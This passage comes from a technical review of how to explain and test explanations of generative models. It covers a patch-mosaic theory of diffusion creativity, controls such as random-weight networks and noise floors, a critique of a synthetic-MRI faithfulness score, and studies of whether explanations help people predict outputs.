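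The best denoiser with translation symmetry but no locality could produce only shifted copies of training images. If it had locality but no translation symmetry, each neighbourhood would move towards a training patch from the same position, and distant neighbourhoods could move towards patches from different training images. A denoiser with both can use patches from any position in any training image. It produces a mosaic of training patches in which every pixel matches the centre of the training patch most similar to that pixel's surroundings.

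Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. An ideal denoiser could produce only those two. If each pixel depends only on a 3 by 3 pixel neighbourhood, the only requirement for the finished image is that every pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. A single white pixel on a black background breaks this rule, but vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy it. On a 32 by 32 pixel grid whose edges wrap around, such stripes alone account for about 4.9 million possible images.

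### How well the theory predicts pictures

The theory's formula generates pictures from the training data without training a network. Kamb and Ganguli calibrated only one setting to the trained networks, the size of the neighbourhood, which shrinks as denoising proceeds. They gave the formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. For two kinds of convolutional network and four sets of small images, the median $r^2$ was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

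The theory also explains the familiar mistake of drawing trousers with three legs. Late in denoising, each neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a picture can develop into a trouser leg without information about how many legs there already are. Networks trained on pictures of clothing made this mistake, and the formula produced the same error from the same noise.

Many image generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other and so violate the patch theory's assumption of locality. For a publicly available model with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median $r^2$ over 100 pictures was about 0.77. The ideal denoiser, which only copies, reached 0.48 on the same pictures, so some of the agreement requires little more than a similar arrangement of light and dark areas. The patch theory does considerably better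 than that, but it misses much of what makes the pictures recognisable. In the largest group of examples, the model seemed to turn part of the predicted mosaic into a coherent object and smooth out the background. The theory doesn't explain how attention does this.

### Small changes to the network

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that locality can't be the whole explanation. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated pictures from the same starting noise. Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, so adding more of them gives each pixel a larger neighbourhood.

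| Network | Generated faces |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | fairly realistic and new |
| Four pooling layers | mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | badly distorted |
| Fewer channels | blurred |
| Circular padding, so that opposite edges join | facial features ignore their usual positions |

Some of these results fit well with the theory, which predicts more copying with larger neighbourhoods and less coherent pictures with smaller ones. The theory also has a version for circular padding, which removes the positional information a network gets from the edges of an image. Kamb and Ganguli had found that circular padding made generated digits look more like textures.

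The blurred faces are harder to explain. The theory assumes that a network learns the best local denoiser, but the network with fewer channels evidently can't, even though it has the same neighbourhood size as the standard one. Networks can also produce new images without locality. Levine and Weiss trained fully connected networks, in which every pixel can affect every other. The network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units copied the training faces, while those with 500 or 100 units produced new but less detailed ones.

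Researchers have also proved what some simpler networks will generate. A linear denoiser produces a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data. Two datasets with the same mean and covariance therefore give the same distribution of outputs, even if one has two clusters and the other has three. In such a case, an explanation based on the training data has to include what the network could learn from that data.

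The patch theory still explains convolutional networks well when they have enough capacity to learn the best local denoiser. It explains much less about networks with attention, and it can't be assumed to hold for a convolutional network that is too small. The experiments on both sides used small images, and Levine and Weiss judged their results mainly by eye.

The training set of 1,000 faces also makes copying unusually easy. With many more faces, the network with four pooling layers might produce new ones. Before attributing a copied face to the network's design, an analyst should train the same network on a larger set and check whether it still copies.

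## Testing whether an explanation is correct

Before accepting an explanation, a reader should find out how its authors tested it, because many authors do very little testing. *Explainable Generative AI* sorts its 45 empirical studies by evaluation method. The shares below come from counting the studies it cites for each method, and they overlap because many studies used more than one.

| Evaluation | Studies | Share of the 45 |
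|---|---|---|
| Metrics | 23 | 51% |
| Anecdotes, such as looking over a few examples | 14 | 31% |
| Expert judgement | 9 | 20% |
| Case studies | at least 2 | 4% |
| Surveys | at least 1 | 2% |
| None, for at least one technique | 13 | 29% |

Eleven of the 13 studies in the last row appear under no other heading, so about a quarter of the studies in the review have no evaluation.

A study can also report metrics without testing whether its explanations are correct. For 12 of the 23 studies with metrics, the review cites only measures of the model's own performance, such as accuracy or reconstruction error. An anomaly detector can be 99% accurate even if the chart of its most important features is wrong. Other studies measured other properties of the explanation, such as readability or user satisfaction.

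### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Usefulness is how much it helps them with a task, such as predicting the model's next output or correcting a mistake.

An explanation can have one of these properties without another. A complete record of a network's arithmetic would be faithful but useless to most readers. The rule "letters that begin with 'Unfortunately' are rejections" helps predict a letter's outcome, but it doesn't explain why the model rejects anyone.

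The thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* compared explanations under four conditions, one of which combined SHAP with text from a GPT model. It concluded that fluent language strongly influenced how credible people found an explanation, even when the explanation didn't match the model. Asking users whether an explanation seems right is therefore a poor test of whether it is faithful to the model.

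Faithfulness has no single measure either. Nguyen cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that a test of faithfulness is meaningful only relative to the definition it assumes. The analyst has to choose that definition before testing.

### When several explanations fit

Suppose an analyst has tested a loan-letter model on only two prompts. One mentions a missed payment and a high debt ratio, and the other mentions neither. The model rejects 20% of applicants with the first prompt and 4% with the second. "Only the missed payment matters" and "only the debt ratio matters" both fit these results perfectly. Two more prompts can separate them:

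| Prompt mentions | Measured rejection rate | Prediction if only the missed payment matters | Prediction if only the debt ratio matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Missed payment only | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| High debt ratio only | 4% | 4% | 20% |

Over all four prompts, the first explanation has an average error of zero and the second has an average error of 8 percentage points.

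*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general version of this argument. The analyst has to fix a set of questions with weights $\mu$, a set of permitted explanations $\mathcal{E}$, and a measure of error $D$. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D\bigl(a(q),\, a_e(q)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $a(q)$ is the model's actual answer to question $q$ and $a_e(q)$ is the answer one would predict from the explanation. If exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several incompatible explanations tie, the analyst should report all of them, because choosing one would be arbitrary. When some explanation fits perfectly, dropping questions can never break a tie and may create new ones, as happens in the table without its last two rows.

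Several explanations can be valid even after the questions and the measure of error are fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The trained network contained many circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the computation alone, that computed XOR perfectly. The researchers also found several valid interpretations of what any given circuit computed. Large image and language models presumably allow many more explanations.

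Ties between explanations have two main sources. One is too much freedom in the form of the explanation, which the analyst can reduce by allowing only simple explanations. The other is redundancy in the model. If two components do the same job, the analyst has to remove both to see the effect.

### The basic test

Nguyen gives one rule for testing any feature attribution. The analyst changes only the features that were eligible for credit, keeps everything else at its real value, and recomputes the score named in the attribution contract.

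In the translation example, suppose the attribution credits "black" in the English prompt for the French word "noir", with "Le chien est" held fixed. The test is to delete "black", leave "Le chien est" in place and measure the change in the log-probability of "noir". Deleting "chien" would test a different claim.

With a longer ranking, the analyst can use a deletion test like the one for MExGen, or an insertion test, which starts with the words hidden and restores the highest-ranked ones first. If an attribution method calculates its scores by deleting words, a deletion test partly repeats that calculation. Replacing the words with likely alternatives is a more independent check.

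If the attribution explains a whole sentence or letter, the analyst should change the prompt and rescore the original text under the new prompt, rather than generate a new text. If deleting "black" leads the model to write "Le chien est blanc", this shows what the model writes without the word, but doesn't show how much the word contributed to the probability of the original sentence. If the model returns only text, without probabilities, the analyst can't rescore the original and has to make a different claim, such as one about how often the model writes a rejection.

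To test a claim about a denoising stage, an analyst alters that stage, perhaps by changing its noise schedule, and runs the process to the end. The analyst then compares the finished output's score with and without the change. Changing a word in the prompt would not test the stage. Stopping early would be misleading, because later steps may undo the effect of the change or amplify it.

### Controls

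Deleting any ten words from a prompt will probably disturb the output, so a fall in the score means little without a comparison. The first control is therefore to delete the same number of words using a random ranking. A ranking that is no better than random has a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of beating all of 20 random ones. Nguyen's Integrated Gradients rankings passed this kind of test on most targets although they failed completeness, and the two results had a correlation of only −0.26. A method's mathematical guarantees therefore can't replace the test.

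Claims about a network's internals need a stricter control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from the activations.

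The random network had learned nothing about film reviews, but it still passed on information about the words in each sentence. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the weak correlations. It won't always be enough, because some effects are much larger than chance but no larger than those in a random network. An analyst who finds a "sentiment feature" should therefore run the same search on a network with random weights. This check matters for sparse autoencoders too, because earlier work found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised language models.

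An analyst can run a control without retraining the model by randomising one block of the network, applying a random rotation to the activations or shuffling the labels. Each control rules out a different alternative explanation, so the analyst should report which control the result outperformed.

Random seeds can affect the explanation method, the generator and any extra network trained for the explanation. The analyst should vary each seed separately. If a sparse autoencoder finds a "cat" feature with one training seed and nothing similar with the next four, the feature is a weak basis for an explanation. Agreement between seeds is only a minimum requirement, because a biased method can produce the same wrong explanation with every seed.

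Another control is to plant a change at a known time, as Yeung and colleagues did by switching prompts partway through generation, and check whether the method finds it. A method that misses the planted change shouldn't be trusted to find natural ones. Even if it finds large planted changes, it may still miss subtle ones.

The changes should also be ones the model could have produced, like the on-policy edits to chains of thought. For the loan letter, "payments missed: 0" is a better test than leaving the number blank.

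### How an effect of 0.08 can disappear

Claims about a range of outputs need a noise floor, which is the difference between two sets of outputs generated under identical conditions. Suppose an analyst believes that mentioning delivery times in a prompt affects whether a model chooses supplier A or B. The model chooses A in 27 of 50 outputs with the mention and 23 of 50 without it, so the total variation distance between the two sets is |0.54 − 0.46| = 0.08.

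The analyst then draws another 50 outputs from the first prompt, changing only the random numbers. The model chooses A in 22 (44%). The two sets from the same prompt differ by 10 percentage points, more than the supposed effect.

One pair of sets gives only a rough estimate of the noise floor. If the true share is 50%, two sets of 50 differ by 0.08 on average, and about one pair in 20 differs by 0.20 or more. The average is above zero because the distance can't be negative, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

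The analyst then draws 1,000 new outputs from each prompt. The model chooses A in 50.6% of outputs with the mention and 49.8% without it. The difference has shrunk to 0.008, which is less than the average difference of 0.018 between two sets of 1,000 outputs from the same prompt. A real effect of 0.08 would very probably have shown up, because it is more than three standard errors.

The average difference that random sampling alone produces between two sets of outputs rises with the number of possible outcomes. With five equally likely suppliers and 50 outputs per set, two sets from the same prompt would differ by about 0.16 on average. A fixed threshold such as "ignore anything below 0.1" can therefore mistake random variation for a real difference.

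Bigelow and colleagues measured the noise floor in their study of forking points. With 200 draws, the average distance was 0.0442 between sets from the same run and 0.0451 between separate runs, so repeating the run added almost nothing beyond ordinary sampling error. They also point out that the high-sample reference results have their own noise floor, and that an estimate sharing draws with its reference will look too accurate, so the two sets of draws must be independent.

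### Tests for each kind of claim

The table applies these rules to the main kinds of explanation.

| Claim | Test | Control | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: these words led to this output | Change the credited words, hold the rest fixed and rescore the original output | Random rankings; realistic replacement words | The score falls no further than with random rankings |
| Distribution: this part of the prompt changes how often an outcome occurs | Draw many outputs with and without it and compare the rates | Two independent sets from the unchanged prompt | The difference is within the noise floor |
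| Step: the outcome was settled here | For text, resample before and after the step; for denoising, alter the stage and run to the end | The noise floor; equal changes at other steps; a change planted at a known time | Other steps matter as much, or the method misses the planted change |
| Same-noise counterfactual: this output would have been different | Make one change and replay the saved noise | A replay with no change; for recovered noise, other noise models that fit | The unchanged replay differs from the original, or the answer depends on the noise model |
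| Internal feature: this feature helped to produce the output | Alter the feature during generation and measure the finished output | Random directions of equal size; the same search in a randomised network | Random directions have the same effect, or the random network has equally convincing features |
| Training data: these examples shaped the output | Remove them, retrain and regenerate from the same noise | Removal of the same number at random; several training seeds | The output changes no more than after random removals |

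A passed test supports only the claim in its own row, so evidence about one rejection letter doesn't settle what affects the rejection rate.

For training data, the linear datamodeling score is a more general version of the last test. Both require retraining, which is impractical for the largest models. For those models, the analyst should describe an attribution as an estimate and say which smaller models, if any, researchers have checked the method on.

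### A study of synthetic MRI scans

*Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (Dey and Saikia, 2026) reports a "faithfulness score" for explanations of generated breast scans. Dey and Saikia trained a diffusion model on 11,860 MRI images, giving it an outline of the anatomy as an extra input. They then used three existing networks to link each generated scan to prototypes, which are learned patterns that represent typical patches of the training images.

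Each network finds the region of the scan closest to each prototype and measures the similarity $g_j$. The influence of prototype $j$ among $m$ prototypes is

$$\text{NIS}_j = \frac{\exp(g_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \exp(g_k)}$$

The faithfulness score combines these influences with the correlation between each prototype and the matching region of the scan $x$:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{NIS}_j \cdot \text{corr}(p_j, x)$$

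The network called EPPNet scored 0.1534, ProtoPool scored 0.1420 and PPNet scored 0.0965. Dey and Saikia conclude that EPPNet gives the most reliable explanations.

The experiment doesn't support this conclusion. Their claim is about which training data influenced a generated scan, so the test should change the training data, but they changed neither the data nor the generator. The networks only compared finished scans with learned patterns, so they would give a scan the same score whichever model had produced it, and would give even a real scan a "faithfulness" score.

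The formula also lowers the maximum possible score as the number of prototypes, $m$, increases. The influences add up to 1 and a correlation can't exceed 1, so the sum is at most 1 and the score is at most $1/m$. A perfect match with ten prototypes would score 0.1, less than the 0.12 for a mediocre match with five prototypes and correlations of 0.6. As printed, the formula allows a score of 0.1534 only if there are six or fewer prototypes. Dey and Saikia don't give the number of prototypes, so a reader can't tell whether 0.1534 is high or whether the three scores are comparable.

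They report no random control and no spread for the faithfulness scores, so the gap between 0.1534 and 0.1420 could be noise. They give spreads for three measures of image quality, but these assess the scans rather than the explanations. The training described for the prototype networks also rewards correct classification. Because this dataset has only one class, a classifier that always gives the same answer would always be right, so this part of the training can't favour one set of prototypes over another.

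Dey and Saikia also looked at the denoising trajectory and saw anatomical outlines emerge from the noise. They interpret this as the model focusing on anatomically relevant areas. But the model received an outline of the breast from the start, and they didn't alter any step to see how the output would change.

A proper test would apply the removal test that Liu and colleagues used for TID to the training scans behind the highest-ranked prototypes, keeping the anatomical outlines the same. An easier check would be to score real scans that the generator never saw. If they scored as high as generated scans, the score would be measuring resemblance. Until someone runs such tests, the prototypes are useful for finding similar-looking tissue but shouldn't be accepted as evidence of what the generator learned from particular patients.

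### Whether explanations help people predict outputs

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is usually the better test, since an explanation can reveal the original answer without helping people predict other outputs.

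A fair study also has to measure how well people predict without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore collects predictions before and after people see it. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, the explanation contributed at most 15 percentage points.

Few user studies measure this for models that generate open-ended text or images. *Explainable Generative AI* includes some related work, such as a study by Leimeister and colleagues in which suitable explanations helped people notice false statements in a model's output. Noticing false statements is a different skill from predicting what the model will write.

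Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, asked GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old, to summarise news articles and give medical suggestions, and to explain its approach each time. The exact wording of a new summary is impossible to predict, so the researchers split each explanation into separate items. For example, if an explanation says that a summary should include the key event, and a new article is about the opening of the Olympics, a reader would expect the summary to mention the opening.

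Precision is the share of the expected items that appear in the new output. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the new inputs to which an explanation applies, so an explanation that covers very different articles scores higher. The model wrote its explanation either before or after the output.

| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | before | 0.52 | 0.81 |
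| News summaries | after | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | before | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | after | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The explanations therefore described the model's behaviour fairly well for news and poorly for medical advice. As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues had the model write new outputs while following its earlier explanation, and precision rose to 1.00. This suggests that the medical scores were low because the model departed from its explanation, not because the measure was faulty. The medical figures are less certain than the news figures, because the software split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly and only 52 of the 90 new medical inputs were usable.

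The study doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone. Six student annotators, three for each task, checked whether items from the explanation appeared in the new input and output. They didn't predict the outputs themselves, and there was no condition without an explanation. Almost any news summary includes the key event, so readers could expect some items without an explanation. If they would have expected 80% of the items anyway, a precision of 0.81 means the explanation added almost nothing.

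Because studies with people are slow and expensive, researchers often replace the people with a second model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains an "agent model" to reproduce another model's predictions and measures how much explanations improve its accuracy. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used this way can bypass the explanation. A capable model may answer the question itself, and its answer will often match that of the model under study. Running the second model without the explanation, or with one from an unrelated case, would help detect this.

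Random sampling requires another change to the design. If a model given a certain prompt rejects the applicant in 80% of samples, someone who knows this and always predicts rejection will be right only 80% of the time. No explanation of the prompt can improve on that, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the random draws. A better test asks people to estimate the rejection rate. Someone who guesses 50% before reading the explanation and 75% afterwards has reduced their error from 30 percentage points to 5.
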